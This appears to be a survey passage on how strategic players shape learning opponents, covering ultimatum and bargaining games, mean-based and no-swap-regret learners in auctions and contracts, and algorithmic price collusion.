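Almost any split can be a Nash equilibrium in both games. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer does best by offering 40 percent to a responder that refuses anything less. Game theorists traditionally predicted that the proposer would take nearly everything, because a responder that has received an offer always earns more by accepting it.

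### Choosing between two offers

Hutter studied an ultimatum game with $10 and two possible offers, a fair split of 5 each and an unfair split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The responder always accepts the fair split. If the proposer offers it with probability $f$ and the responder accepts the unfair one with probability $a$, their average payoffs are

$$V_P = 5f + 8(1-f)a, \qquad V_R = 5f + 2(1-f)a.$$

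An unfair offer earns the proposer $8a$ on average and a fair one earns 5, so the fair offer earns more when $a$ is below 5/8. The proposer's naive gradient is the difference, $5 - 8a$. The responder's naive gradient is $2(1-f)$, which is positive as long as the proposer makes any unfair offers, so a naive responder keeps learning to accept more of them.

The outcome for two naive learners depends on which one adapts first. If both adjust their probabilities directly, in small steps and at the same rate, the quantity $(1-f)^2 + 5a - 4a^2$ stays constant, so they reach the fair split only if $f$ starts above $2a - 1/4$. When both probabilities start at 0.5, they end at 8 and 2. If the responder starts by accepting only a quarter of unfair offers, the proposer can switch to fair offers before the responder learns to accept unfair ones.

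A LOLA responder also considers how its refusals affect the proposer. By the first-order formula, its gradient is

$$2(1-f) - \eta\,(50 - 32a).$$

If $\eta$ is above 1/9, this is always negative. The responder is the shaper here, and the proposer is the learner. The responder refuses unfair offers more and more often until the proposer makes only fair ones. Compared with the 8 and 2 split, the responder gains 3 and the proposer loses 3.

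In Hutter's version, the players' probabilities change very slowly near 0 and 1, so a proposer that almost never makes fair offers barely reacts to refusals. Even a LOLA responder then learns to accept more. At other points, with $\eta = 1$, the LOLA responder learns to refuse. An SOS responder always learns to accept more, because SOS can't reverse LookAhead's direction when a player has only one parameter.

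A responder can give the proposer a reason to switch to fair offers by refusing only some unfair ones. If it accepts 60 percent of them, it earns 0.80 less per unfair offer on average than if it always accepted, and the proposer gains 0.20 by switching. If it refuses them all, it loses 2 each time, and the proposer gains 5 by switching. The responder then loses 2.5 times as much per round, but the proposer has 25 times the incentive to switch. If the proposer learns at a speed proportional to its incentive, the responder loses less in total by refusing every unfair offer, because its losses end when the proposer stops making them.

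The proposer can also shape the responder. A LOLA proposer's gradient is $5 - 8a - 32\eta(1-f)$. With $\eta$ at 0.1, a proposer that has only made unfair offers keeps making them if the responder accepts more than 22.5 percent of them. It does so despite the rejections because its update accounts for the responder learning to accept. If both players use LOLA with $\eta$ above 5/32, a proposer that makes only unfair offers and a responder that rejects them all stay stuck with nothing because, as in chicken, each player's update assumes that the other is about to give way.

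### Demanding 80 out of 100

Suppose two players divide 100 in the demand game, and the shaper always demands 80. The learner's best response is to demand 20. Whether this transfers or creates payoff depends on how the players would otherwise have divided the 100.

| Baseline | Shaper's gain | Learner's change | Transferred | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (50, 50) | 30 | −30 | 30 | 0 |
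| Frequent disagreement (20, 20) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The second baseline is a mixed equilibrium in which each player demands 80 with probability three-quarters and 20 otherwise. Their demands clash in 56 percent of rounds. The shaper's commitment ends these clashes, and the shaper keeps all of the resulting gain.

If the players start from an even split, the shaper first has to teach the learner to accept less. Suppose the shaper faces the frequency-tracking learner from the stag hunt, which now starts with ten remembered demands of 50 and keeps demanding 50 in a tie. After $n$ demands of 80, demanding 50 earns the learner an average of $500/(n+10)$ against the shaper's past demands. This average falls below the 20 it would get by demanding 20 at $n = 16$, so the two clash for 16 rounds. The next table compares three demands over 100 rounds, with an even split as the baseline.

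| Shaper's demand | Rounds of clashes | Shaper's gain | Learner's loss | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 820 | 1,120 | 300 |
| 80 | 16 | 1,720 | 3,320 | 1,600 |
| 90 | 41 | 310 | 4,410 | 4,100 |

A shaper that demands more has to wait longer for the learner to give in, because the learner has less reason to do so. Demanding 90 is the least profitable of the three demands over 100 rounds but the most profitable over 1,000.

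### Two players that refuse to give way

Two shapers that both demand 80 get nothing in every round. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model bargaining in which each player may be stubborn, meaning that it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Rational players can imitate stubborn ones. If two players' demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to concede, and both lose by waiting because they value later payoffs less.

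Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the shares they demand, and $r_2$ the rate at which the second player discounts the future. In equilibrium, unless the first player concedes at the start, it does so at the rate

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{r_2\,(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1}.$$

This rate makes the second player indifferent between conceding and waiting. If it waits, it delays the $1-\alpha_1$ it could have now, but it gets $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1$ more if the first player concedes first.

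Suppose both players demand 80 percent and discount by 1 percent per round. Each then concedes with a probability of about one in 300 per round, so the first concession takes about 150 rounds on average. The longer a player holds out, the more stubborn it looks, as in Schmidt's analysis of chicken. If each had a 1 percent chance of being stubborn at the start, any rational player will have conceded by round 1,382. A rational player's expected discounted payoff is 20 out of 100, the same as if it conceded immediately. That is 30 less than it would get from an immediate even split, and this loss is not transferred to the other player.

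A stronger reputation prevents most of these delays. If the first player has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn and the second still has a 1 percent chance, the second concedes immediately with 90 percent probability. If both are rational, the first player averages 74 and the second averages 20.

A player can also gain by asking for less. If both again have a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, but the first player demands 60 while the second demands 80, the second again concedes immediately with 90 percent probability. The first now averages 56 and the second 40, so both do better than when they both demanded 80. The second player gets more by conceding to a modest demand, so the first must concede faster to make waiting worthwhile for the second. As a result, the first looks stubborn sooner if it hasn't conceded.

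Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness shrinks toward zero. If the possible stubborn demands are also varied enough, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, so a player that discounts half as fast gets two-thirds. This prediction depends on how stubborn players choose their demands. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) let them choose their opening demand strategically and found that rational players could then get any feasible payoff, even when stubbornness was rare. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer found some experimental support for the idea that people imitate stubborn bargainers. When they introduced such bargainers into a laboratory game, participants copied their demands.

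### Why responders learn slowly

A responder loses little by refusing a small offer, so it learns slowly from its payoffs. A proposer loses much more when the responder refuses. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) models this difference with a simple learning rule. Each strategy has a score, and a player chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their scores. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the score of the strategy it used.

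In the simplified game, the players divide 10. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 for itself, and the responder sets the highest demand it will accept. Suppose a player's nine scores start equal and add up to 10, so it uses each strategy 11 percent of the time. If a proposer demands 6 and gets it, its probability of demanding 6 rises to 44 percent. If a responder accepts a demand of 9, it earns only 1, and its probability of repeating that strategy rises to only 19 percent. Proposers soon give up very high demands, and responders then get few chances to learn to accept them.

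Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations of one version of this model from random starting points. After 100,000 rounds, the proposer's most common demand was 9 in only 5 simulations and 6 in 23. The same model quickly reached the traditional prediction in a market where buyers competed to make the highest offer, so the slow learning comes from the payoffs in the ultimatum game.

They compared the model with data from people in four countries who played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the first round, the most common demand was 50 percent in every country. By the tenth, it was still 50 percent in the United States and Slovenia but had risen to 60 percent in Israel, and in Japan 55 and 60 percent were the most common. In simulations that started from each country's early choices, the most common demand typically rose to 60 percent by about round 4 for Israel and stayed at 50 percent for more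 than 1,000 rounds for Slovenia.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether refusals would survive if players occasionally chose a strategy unsuited to the game. They simulated two large populations that divided 40 units, with every strategy equally common at first. When 10 percent of responders and 1 percent of proposers made such errors, proposers settled on offering 9. When 0.01 percent of responders made them, proposers offered 1. The researchers then made errors more common when less was at stake. Responders came to make more errors than proposers, and the offer was 9 in all 16 settings tried. The researchers warn against reading much into that number, since it depends on which errors the players make.

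They explained the result with a game much like Hutter's, in which a fair split gives each player 2 and an unfair one gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. Proposers gain more from unfair offers than fair ones only if responders accept more than two-thirds of the unfair offers. When these offers are rare, responders have little reason to learn to accept them, and random errors push their acceptance rate toward one half. Fair offers can then persist, provided responders are at least about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If an unfair split gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, unfair offers would be the better choice once responders accepted more than 40 percent of them, and these errors could no longer sustain fair offers.

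None of these responders tries to influence the proposer, but their slow learning works much like a commitment to refuse, and the faster-learning proposer adapts to it.

### Changing what people accept

People reject offers of 20 percent about half the time, according to the introduction to Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague's *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*. At that rate, an unfair offer in Hutter's game would earn the proposer 4 on average, less than the 5 from a fair one. The proposer would have to raise the acceptance rate above 62.5 percent to earn more from unfair offers than from fair ones.

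Xiang and colleagues tested whether earlier offers change what people accept. They told 127 participants to expect offers from 60 different proposers, each dividing $20, but the researchers generated the offers themselves. One group received 30 offers that averaged $4, followed by 30 that averaged $8. Another group started with offers that averaged $12 and then received offers that averaged $8. Two more groups started with offers that averaged $8, after which one received lower offers and the other received higher ones.

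The researchers modelled each person's expectation as a running average that started at $10. By their formula, 30 offers of $4 lower it to $4.71, while 30 offers of $12 raise it to $11.76. An $8 offer is then $3.29 better than expected for the first group and $3.76 worse for the second. The two groups rejected identical offers at different rates. People also reported feeling about 0.6 points better on a nine-point scale for each dollar that an offer exceeded the modelled expectation.

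This suggests that a proposer could influence which offers a responder later accepts by first changing what the responder expects. But a real proposer that made low offers to do this would lose money whenever a responder rejected one, whereas the researchers had no such cost.

Responders can also train proposers. In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability* (Na, Chung and colleagues, 2021), 48 people played 40 rounds as responders against each of two supposed teams, which were really computer programs. Each offer was a share of $20. With one team, the next offer rose after a rejection and fell after an acceptance, by $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability, within limits of $1 and $9. With the other team, people's choices had no effect on later offers.

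Offers averaged $5.90 from the team participants could influence and $4.80 from the other. Participants rejected about half of each team's offers overall, but when offers were of similar size, they rejected more from the team they could influence. They rejected 66 percent of its offers between $4 and $6, compared with 45 percent for the other team, and 28 percent of its offers between $7 and $9, compared with 8 percent. In an online replication with 1,342 people, offers averaged $6.00 and $5.00. A model in which people consider the effects of their choices two rounds ahead predicted their decisions better than one without planning.

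Higher offers didn't necessarily mean higher earnings, because people had to keep rejecting offers to raise them. If offers can't go below $1 or above $9, someone who accepts everything ends up with $1 per round and leaves the other side $19. The best simple cut-off in a long game is to accept only offers of $8 or more, which earns the responder about $4.17 per round and leaves the other side $5.83. The responder gains $3.17 compared with accepting everything, but the rejections destroy $10 per round. The responder has to keep refusing because these programs lower their offers again whenever it accepts, whereas in Hutter's game it can stop once the proposer has learned to make fair offers.

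## Auctions and contracts with a no-regret learner

A shaper that always demands 80 out of 100 makes a Stackelberg commitment and waits for the learner to respond. Its Stackelberg value is the most it can average with any such commitment. Against a mean-based learner, which favours the action with the highest total payoff so far, a shaper can sometimes average more by changing its strategy partway through. Sellers and employers can do this by offering generous terms at first and withdrawing them later.

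### A sequence that beats every commitment

Deng and colleagues gave the first example in an ordinary matrix game. The shaper's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is zero. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Mid and the shaper gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages zero when the learner plays Left and at most zero when the learner plays Right.

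Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the shaper plays Top in the first 500 and Bottom in the rest. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
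| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

The shaper gets nothing for the first 550 rounds and 2 per round for the remaining 450, so it averages 0.9 per round. The learner earns 50 points in the first 500 rounds, loses them in the next 50 and gets nothing after that, so its total is zero.

Over the whole run, the shaper plays Top and Bottom equally often, as it would if it committed to an even mix. If the learner played Right against that mix, the shaper would lose as much when it played Top as it gained when it played Bottom. With the sequence, the learner plays Right only when the shaper plays Bottom. No fixed commitment can achieve this, because the learner's choice then can't depend on which action the shaper is about to take. The learner doesn't switch to Mid, its best response to Bottom, because Mid's total still includes 500 losses from the first half.

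Against the even mix, the learner would also get zero, so the shaper's whole gain of 0.9 is created surplus. But the shaper could have earned its Stackelberg value of zero by always playing Top, which would have given the learner 0.1 per round. Relative to that commitment, 0.1 of the gain is transferred from the learner and 0.8 is created.

In *Mean-based algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) calculated the learner's payoff in this game and showed that its average regret vanishes. No single action would have earned it more than zero, so it met its guarantee. They conclude that such learners are better described as predictable than as exploitable. Still, the learner could have earned 450 points by playing Mid instead of Right every time. This kind of loss counts under the stricter no-swap-regret standard but not under the ordinary no-regret standard.

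### Why the sequence fails against no swap regret

A shaper facing a learner with no swap regret can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. To prove this, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the action the learner played. Within each group, the frequencies of the shaper's actions work like a commitment. If the learner has no swap regret, its action in each group must be close to a best response to those frequencies, except in groups that cover a vanishing share of the run. The shaper's average payoff in each remaining group therefore can't noticeably exceed its Stackelberg value. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner with only two actions.

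*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that when the shaper tries the sequence on such a learner, the learner switches from Left to Right and starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. In those rounds Right earns 0 and Mid would have earned 1, so the learner soon moves to Mid. The shaper then loses 2 points per round for most of the second half.

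This protection can take a long time to take effect. In another of Hartline's examples, the shaper gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets a small amount $\varepsilon$ if it answers Up with Right. All other payoffs are zero. The shaper's Stackelberg value is zero because the learner's best response to Up is Right. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the learner loses only 0.001 each time it answers Up with Left. While its swap regret still averages 0.0005 per round, it may be making this mistake in half the rounds, which gives the shaper an average of 0.5.

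### Selling to a learning buyer

A seller can use the same kind of sequence to charge a buyer more than the item is worth to the buyer. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that offers the same buyer one item per round. The item costs the seller nothing. Its value to the buyer varies at random from round to round, and only the buyer knows it. For each possible value, the buyer keeps a separate record of how well each bid has done. The seller's Stackelberg value is its revenue from the best fixed price.

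Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of $p$, the buyer buys with probability $1-p$, so the seller's average revenue is $p(1-p)$. The seller's best price is 1/2, which yields 1/4. The buyer's average surplus is 1/8, and trade worth another 1/8 is lost because the buyer doesn't buy when its value is below 1/2.

Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can get revenue arbitrarily close to the item's full average value, which is 1/2 here. The seller then gains 1/4 over the fixed price. Half of this gain comes from the buyer's lost surplus and half from trade that the fixed price prevented.

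The theorem requires a buyer willing to consider bids above its value. It also assumes a finite number of possible values, so this example requires rounding the values to a fine grid, and the result holds approximately. The run must be long, and the seller must know its length to plan the price changes.

A simpler scheme from the same paper shows how the overcharging works. In any round there is a 50 percent chance that the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer, a 25 percent chance that it is worth 1/2, and a 25 percent chance that it is worth 1. The buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The seller gives the item away for free in the first half of the run and charges 1 for it in the second half.

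The buyer never has a reason to stop bidding 1 when its value is 1. When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second, so its total for bidding 1 stays positive until the end. When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 per purchase in the first half and then loses 3/4 per purchase, so it stops bidding 1 two-thirds of the way through the run. The seller averages 1/3 per round and the buyer 1/8.

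In this example, fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all yield revenue of 1/4 but leave the buyer with very different surpluses. How much of the seller's gain is transferred from the buyer and how much is created therefore depends on which price is the baseline. The last two columns show the transferred and created parts, in that order.

| Baseline price | Buyer's surplus at that price | Simple scheme | Full extraction |
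|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12, 0 | 1/4, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 0, 1/12 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1/12 | 0, 1/4 |

Compared with a price of 1/4, the simple scheme also reduces total surplus by 1/24, because the buyer loses more than the seller gains. Compared with a price of 1, it leaves the buyer 1/8 better off. To extract the full value, the seller adds more possible bids and times the free and expensive periods so that the buyer purchases in every round and ends with almost no surplus.

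The buyer in the simple scheme has only two possible bids, yet the seller earns more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues' result for two actions doesn't apply, because a full strategy for the buyer sets a bid for each of its three values, which gives it more than two strategies. Having no swap regret separately for each value isn't enough to keep the seller to its Stackelberg value. Hartline notes that games with private information, like this one, need a stronger condition.

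Braverman and colleagues found a learning rule that protects the buyer. For each value, the buyer also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it did when its value was lower. In the simple scheme, the buyer would see that in the rounds when its value was 1/2, it would have averaged 1/6 instead of zero by stopping two-thirds of the way through, as it did when its value was 1/4. Against this buyer, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

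The buyer can also partly protect itself by never bidding above its value. Suppose it can now bid 1/4, 1/2 or nothing. A bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 loses for the first third of the run and then wins at a price of 1/4. A buyer with value 1 keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total payoff during the first third. The seller averages 7/24 and the buyer 1/6. Each gains 1/24 compared with a fixed price of 1/2. Compared with a fixed price of 1/4, the seller gains 1/24 and the buyer loses 1/12.

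This second scheme is more realistic because it resembles an ordinary auction in which winners pay their bids and the minimum bid falls over time. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers' bids on Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning, but they call their full-extraction auction unnatural. In the standard formats for selling online ads, bidders never gain by bidding above their value, so a learner soon stops doing it.

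### Contracts that stop paying

An employer can similarly pay a worker well at first and then stop paying. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal, who is the shaper, and an agent, who learns how much effort to make. The principal can't see the agent's effort, so it uses a linear contract, which pays the agent a share of the reward that the work produces.

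In their first example, a successful project is worth 1 to the principal. Full effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and idling costs nothing and never succeeds. Two fixed contracts are equally good for the principal. A share of 1/3 is just enough to get moderate effort, and gives the principal 1/3 and the agent nothing, net of effort costs. A share of 2/3 is just enough to get full effort, and gives the principal 1/3 and the agent 1/6.

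Against a mean-based agent, the principal can offer slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the run and nothing for the second. The agent makes full effort in the first half. By then, full and moderate effort have built up almost the same lead over idling. When the pay stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses only 1/6, so the agent drops to moderate effort at once. It keeps working without pay until the last round, when moderate effort's lead runs out. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent falls through its levels of effort one after another.

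The principal averages 5/12 and the agent zero. This is 1/12 more for the principal than under a fixed share of either 1/3 or 2/3. Compared with the 1/3 share, the gain is all new surplus. Compared with the 2/3 share, it is all transferred from the agent, who loses 1/6, twice what the principal gains.

Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the best free-fall contract earns the principal at least as much as any other sequence of linear contracts. The agent responds to the average share it has been offered so far, so moving pay from later rounds to earlier ones keeps it on more productive actions for longer. Free fall may not be best when contracts pay different shares for different outcomes and the principal can change the proportions between those shares over time.

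### When both sides gain from free fall

The agent can also end up better off than under the best fixed contract when several fixed contracts earn the principal about the same but differ greatly in total payoff. The following example fits Guruganesh and colleagues' model. The last column lists the principal's payoff, then the agent's, at the smallest share that makes the agent choose each action.

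| Agent's action | Reward | Agent's cost | Smallest share needed | Principal, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.9, 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.8, 0.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.1 | 90% | 0.8, 1.1 |

The principal's best fixed contract is a share of 10 percent, which gives the principal 0.9 and the agent nothing. Action 4 would produce more than twice as much in total, but the principal would have to give away too much of it.

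In the best free-fall contract, the principal pays a share of 90 percent for eight-ninths of the run and then nothing. The agent chooses action 4 while the pay lasts and action 3 after it stops. The averages are

$$\tfrac{8}{9}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{9}(4) \approx 1.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{8}{9}(1.1) - \tfrac{1}{9}(2.5) = 0.70$$

for the principal and the agent. The principal gains 0.26 over the best fixed contract and the agent gains 0.70, so none of the principal's gain is transferred. The unpaid work at the end makes the generous contract worthwhile for the principal. Compared with a contract that paid 90 percent throughout, however, the agent loses 0.40 and the principal gains 0.36.

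An agent with no swap regret would do worse here because the principal couldn't profit from a free fall. The principal would offer 10 percent throughout, and the agent would get nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that these mutual gains can be very large. Relative to the best fixed contract, in one family of examples with $n$ actions, the principal's payoff grows in proportion to $n$ and the agent's in proportion to $\log n$. Small changes to the rewards don't remove the effect.

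### What the shaper needs to know

All of these schemes depend on timing. If the relationship in the last example ended just before the unpaid period, the principal would average 0.8, less than the 0.9 available from a fixed contract. If the relationship lasted much longer than planned, the agent would shift to less productive actions and eventually stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues showed that as the range of possible end dates widens, the principal can guarantee less of an advantage over the best fixed contract, whatever the end date within that range.

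The shaper also needs to know the learner's payoffs, or it may not even reach its Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the shaper uses, some no-regret learner keeps it a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the games. The learner can do this by acting as if it were in the other game. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), even correct advice about the learner's payoffs may not be enough, because a learner can still punish the shaper whenever it plays its best commitment, until the shaper abandons that commitment.

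Ordinary learning algorithms are not designed to deceive, and Zhang and colleagues found that a shaper can succeed if it knows more about the learner's rule. The shaper spends a small part of the run estimating the learner's payoffs, then makes a commitment that leaves a margin for error. They showed that this works if the learner has two actions and its payoff rises with every update, or if it uses a common gradient-based method with known settings.

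Estimating the learner's payoffs can be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which a shaper can find its best commitment fairly quickly against any learner with no swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so each new test may have to outweigh all the earlier ones. This long memory also makes the learner easy to exploit when the shaper already knows the game.

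A shaper may be unable to work out its best strategy even if it knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Deng and colleagues describe the planning problem as steering a point whose coordinates are the running totals of the learner's actions. The region the point is in determines which action the learner plays next. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that even with this knowledge, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence's payoff in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

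Their proof turns the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them into a game. The shaper has to invest in each point before it can profit from it, and if it invests in two linked points, the learner turns to actions that limit its profit. The result holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, even if the shaper can mix its actions, but it concerns games with many actions and implies little about small ones. For linear contracts, Guruganesh and colleagues' method efficiently finds the best sequence. In zero-sum games, a shaper can also efficiently get close to the best possible total.

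### Choosing a learning algorithm

The learner, or whoever builds it, can limit this kind of steering by choosing a different algorithm. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that among no-regret algorithms, only those with no swap regret ensure that a shaper can't gain by varying its strategy over time. The shaper can still gain from an ordinary commitment, sometimes at the learner's expense, as in the small game with Up and Down. Brown and colleagues proved that if both players have no swap regret, in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium at least one would earn more by switching to its best commitment.

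The protection may also fail when a shaper faces several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners are each rewarded for matching the shaper's action, while the shaper gains when the learners' actions differ. Both learners have no swap regret, but the shaper can still manipulate them jointly.

A learner usually chooses its algorithm without knowing what the shaper wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) calls an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible shaper and clearly better against some. The paper assumes that the shaper knows the algorithm and plays its best response. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but in many games Multiplicative Weights is not, so a learner using it in those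 games could switch to another algorithm and lose nothing against any shaper in the long run.

This still doesn't single out one best algorithm. Infinitely many are Pareto-optimal, and the one that improves on Multiplicative Weights often has swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run outcomes that a shaper can bring about against it. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. Any extra outcomes can benefit the shaper, but as the contract example shows, some may benefit the learner too.

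A learner with some idea of the shaper's payoffs can choose which outcomes to add. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) gives an efficient way to find the no-regret algorithm that earns the most on average for a learner that knows the shaper's possible payoffs and the probability of each. The learner commits to this algorithm first, and the shaper responds. The algorithm offers each possible type of shaper a long-run outcome that that type will want to accept, and falls back on play with no swap regret if the shaper departs from it.

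## Price-setting sellers whose shared gains come from buyers

An outcome that benefits both a shaper and a learner can still harm people outside the game. In the earlier quantity duopoly, where the price is 1 minus total output, suppose the two sellers cut their output from 1/3 each, the competitive equilibrium, to 1/4 each, which is half the monopoly output.

| | Competition | Joint monopoly output | Change |
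|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's profit | 1/9 | 1/8 | +1/72 |
| Total payoff (both sellers) | 2/9 | 1/4 | +1/36 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2/9 | 1/8 | −7/72 |
| Sellers and buyers together | 4/9 | 3/8 | −5/72 |

This is a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but buyers lose three and a half times what the sellers gain. The price rises by 1/6, so buyers pay 6/72 more for the output they still buy, and they lose another 1/72 of surplus on what they no longer buy. The sellers lose 4/72 of profit on those lost sales, so their net gain is 2/72.

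### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can come close to the monopoly level even when neither seller threatens to punish the other for a price cut, as long as one seller is a no-regret learner and the other optimises against it. Economists usually explain such prices by threats, with each seller keeping its price high because it expects the other to punish a cut.

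In their main model, a buyer buys one unit per round from the cheaper of two sellers, at any price up to 1. The sellers have no production costs and choose from $k$ evenly spaced prices. In a Nash equilibrium of a single round, neither seller charges more than $2/k$, so with 100 possible prices, competition keeps the price at 0.02 or less.

Suppose the shaper instead draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round and ignores what the learner does. A learner that charges $p$ makes the sale with probability $1-p$, so it earns $p(1-p)$ on average. It does best by charging 1/2, which earns it an average of 1/4. The shaper then sells whenever it draws a price below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, far more than under competition.

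The shaper does better if it avoids very low prices. Suppose its price is at least $p$ with probability $r/p$, for every $p$ between $r$ and 1. The learner then averages $r$ whichever price in this range it charges, and a little extra weight near the top gives it a reason to charge just under 1. The shaper undercuts it most of the time and averages

$$\int_r^1 p\cdot\frac{r}{p^2}\,dp = r\ln(1/r).$$

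The shaper's average profit is largest at $r = 1/e$, where each seller averages $1/e$, or about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the shaper's best distribution for up to 200 possible prices and found almost the same equal split. Since the buyer always buys one unit, the sellers' whole gain comes from the buyer and no surplus is lost, unlike in the quantity duopoly.

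The shaper's prices never react to the learner's, so the shaper can't use them to threaten the learner. The learner charges a high price because it earns as much from occasional sales at high prices as from frequent sales at low ones. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably in the long run by switching to another algorithm.

The proofs cover many more strategies but guarantee much less. A shaper that earns at least as much as it would from evenly random prices gets at least 6/625 of the monopoly revenue in the long run, for any number of prices from 20 up. If the shaper earns an average of $c$ per round, it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds. A learner that always charged $c/2$ would win or share the sale in those rounds and average at least $c^2/8$, so a no-regret learner gets at least that much in the long run. For a shaper that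 averages 0.37, this guarantees the learner only 0.017. The results extend to markets where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, if buyers respond strongly enough to price differences.

High prices depend on one seller shaping the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if both sellers are instead mean-based no-regret learners, they end up at competitive prices, because each learns to avoid the highest price, then the next highest, and so on. The proof's upper bound on the time this takes grows like $k^{3k}$, so it gives little idea of how soon buyers would benefit.

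A regulator could also look for the shaper. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing sellers for what amounts to swap regret, and the shaper here would fail that audit. The learner charges just under 1, so in hindsight the shaper would have earned almost 1 per round, instead of 0.37, by always charging slightly less than the learner. It doesn't undercut the learner because the learner would lower its own price in response.

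### Exploiting a rival or sharing with it

Pricing algorithms can also learn to use threats. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed this with Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given recent market prices. The algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level and learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually returning to high prices.

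A shaper can exploit these algorithms after they have finished training. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023), a shaper tried different prices against a trained Q-learner to map its responses. The shaper then searched for the price sequence that earned it the most, or for one that raised both sellers' profits equally. The shaper's average profit comes first in each pair.

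| Origin of the Q-learner | Shaper maximises its own profit | Shaper raises both profits |
|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.600, 0.000 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.243, 0.000 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.363, 0.229 | 0.255, 0.255 |

The three rows use different models of demand, so their profits aren't comparable with one another.

Sharing costs the shaper more profit than it gives the rival. Against the algorithm from Calvano and colleagues, the shaper gives up 0.108 in profit per round to raise its rival's by 0.026. But a firm that suddenly loses profit is likely to retrain its algorithm or turn it off. When Rocher and colleagues let both sides keep retraining, profits slowly fell. Sharing gives the rival less reason to intervene. Both firms still earn more than at the competitive equilibrium, and the extra profit comes from buyers.

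### Language models as sellers

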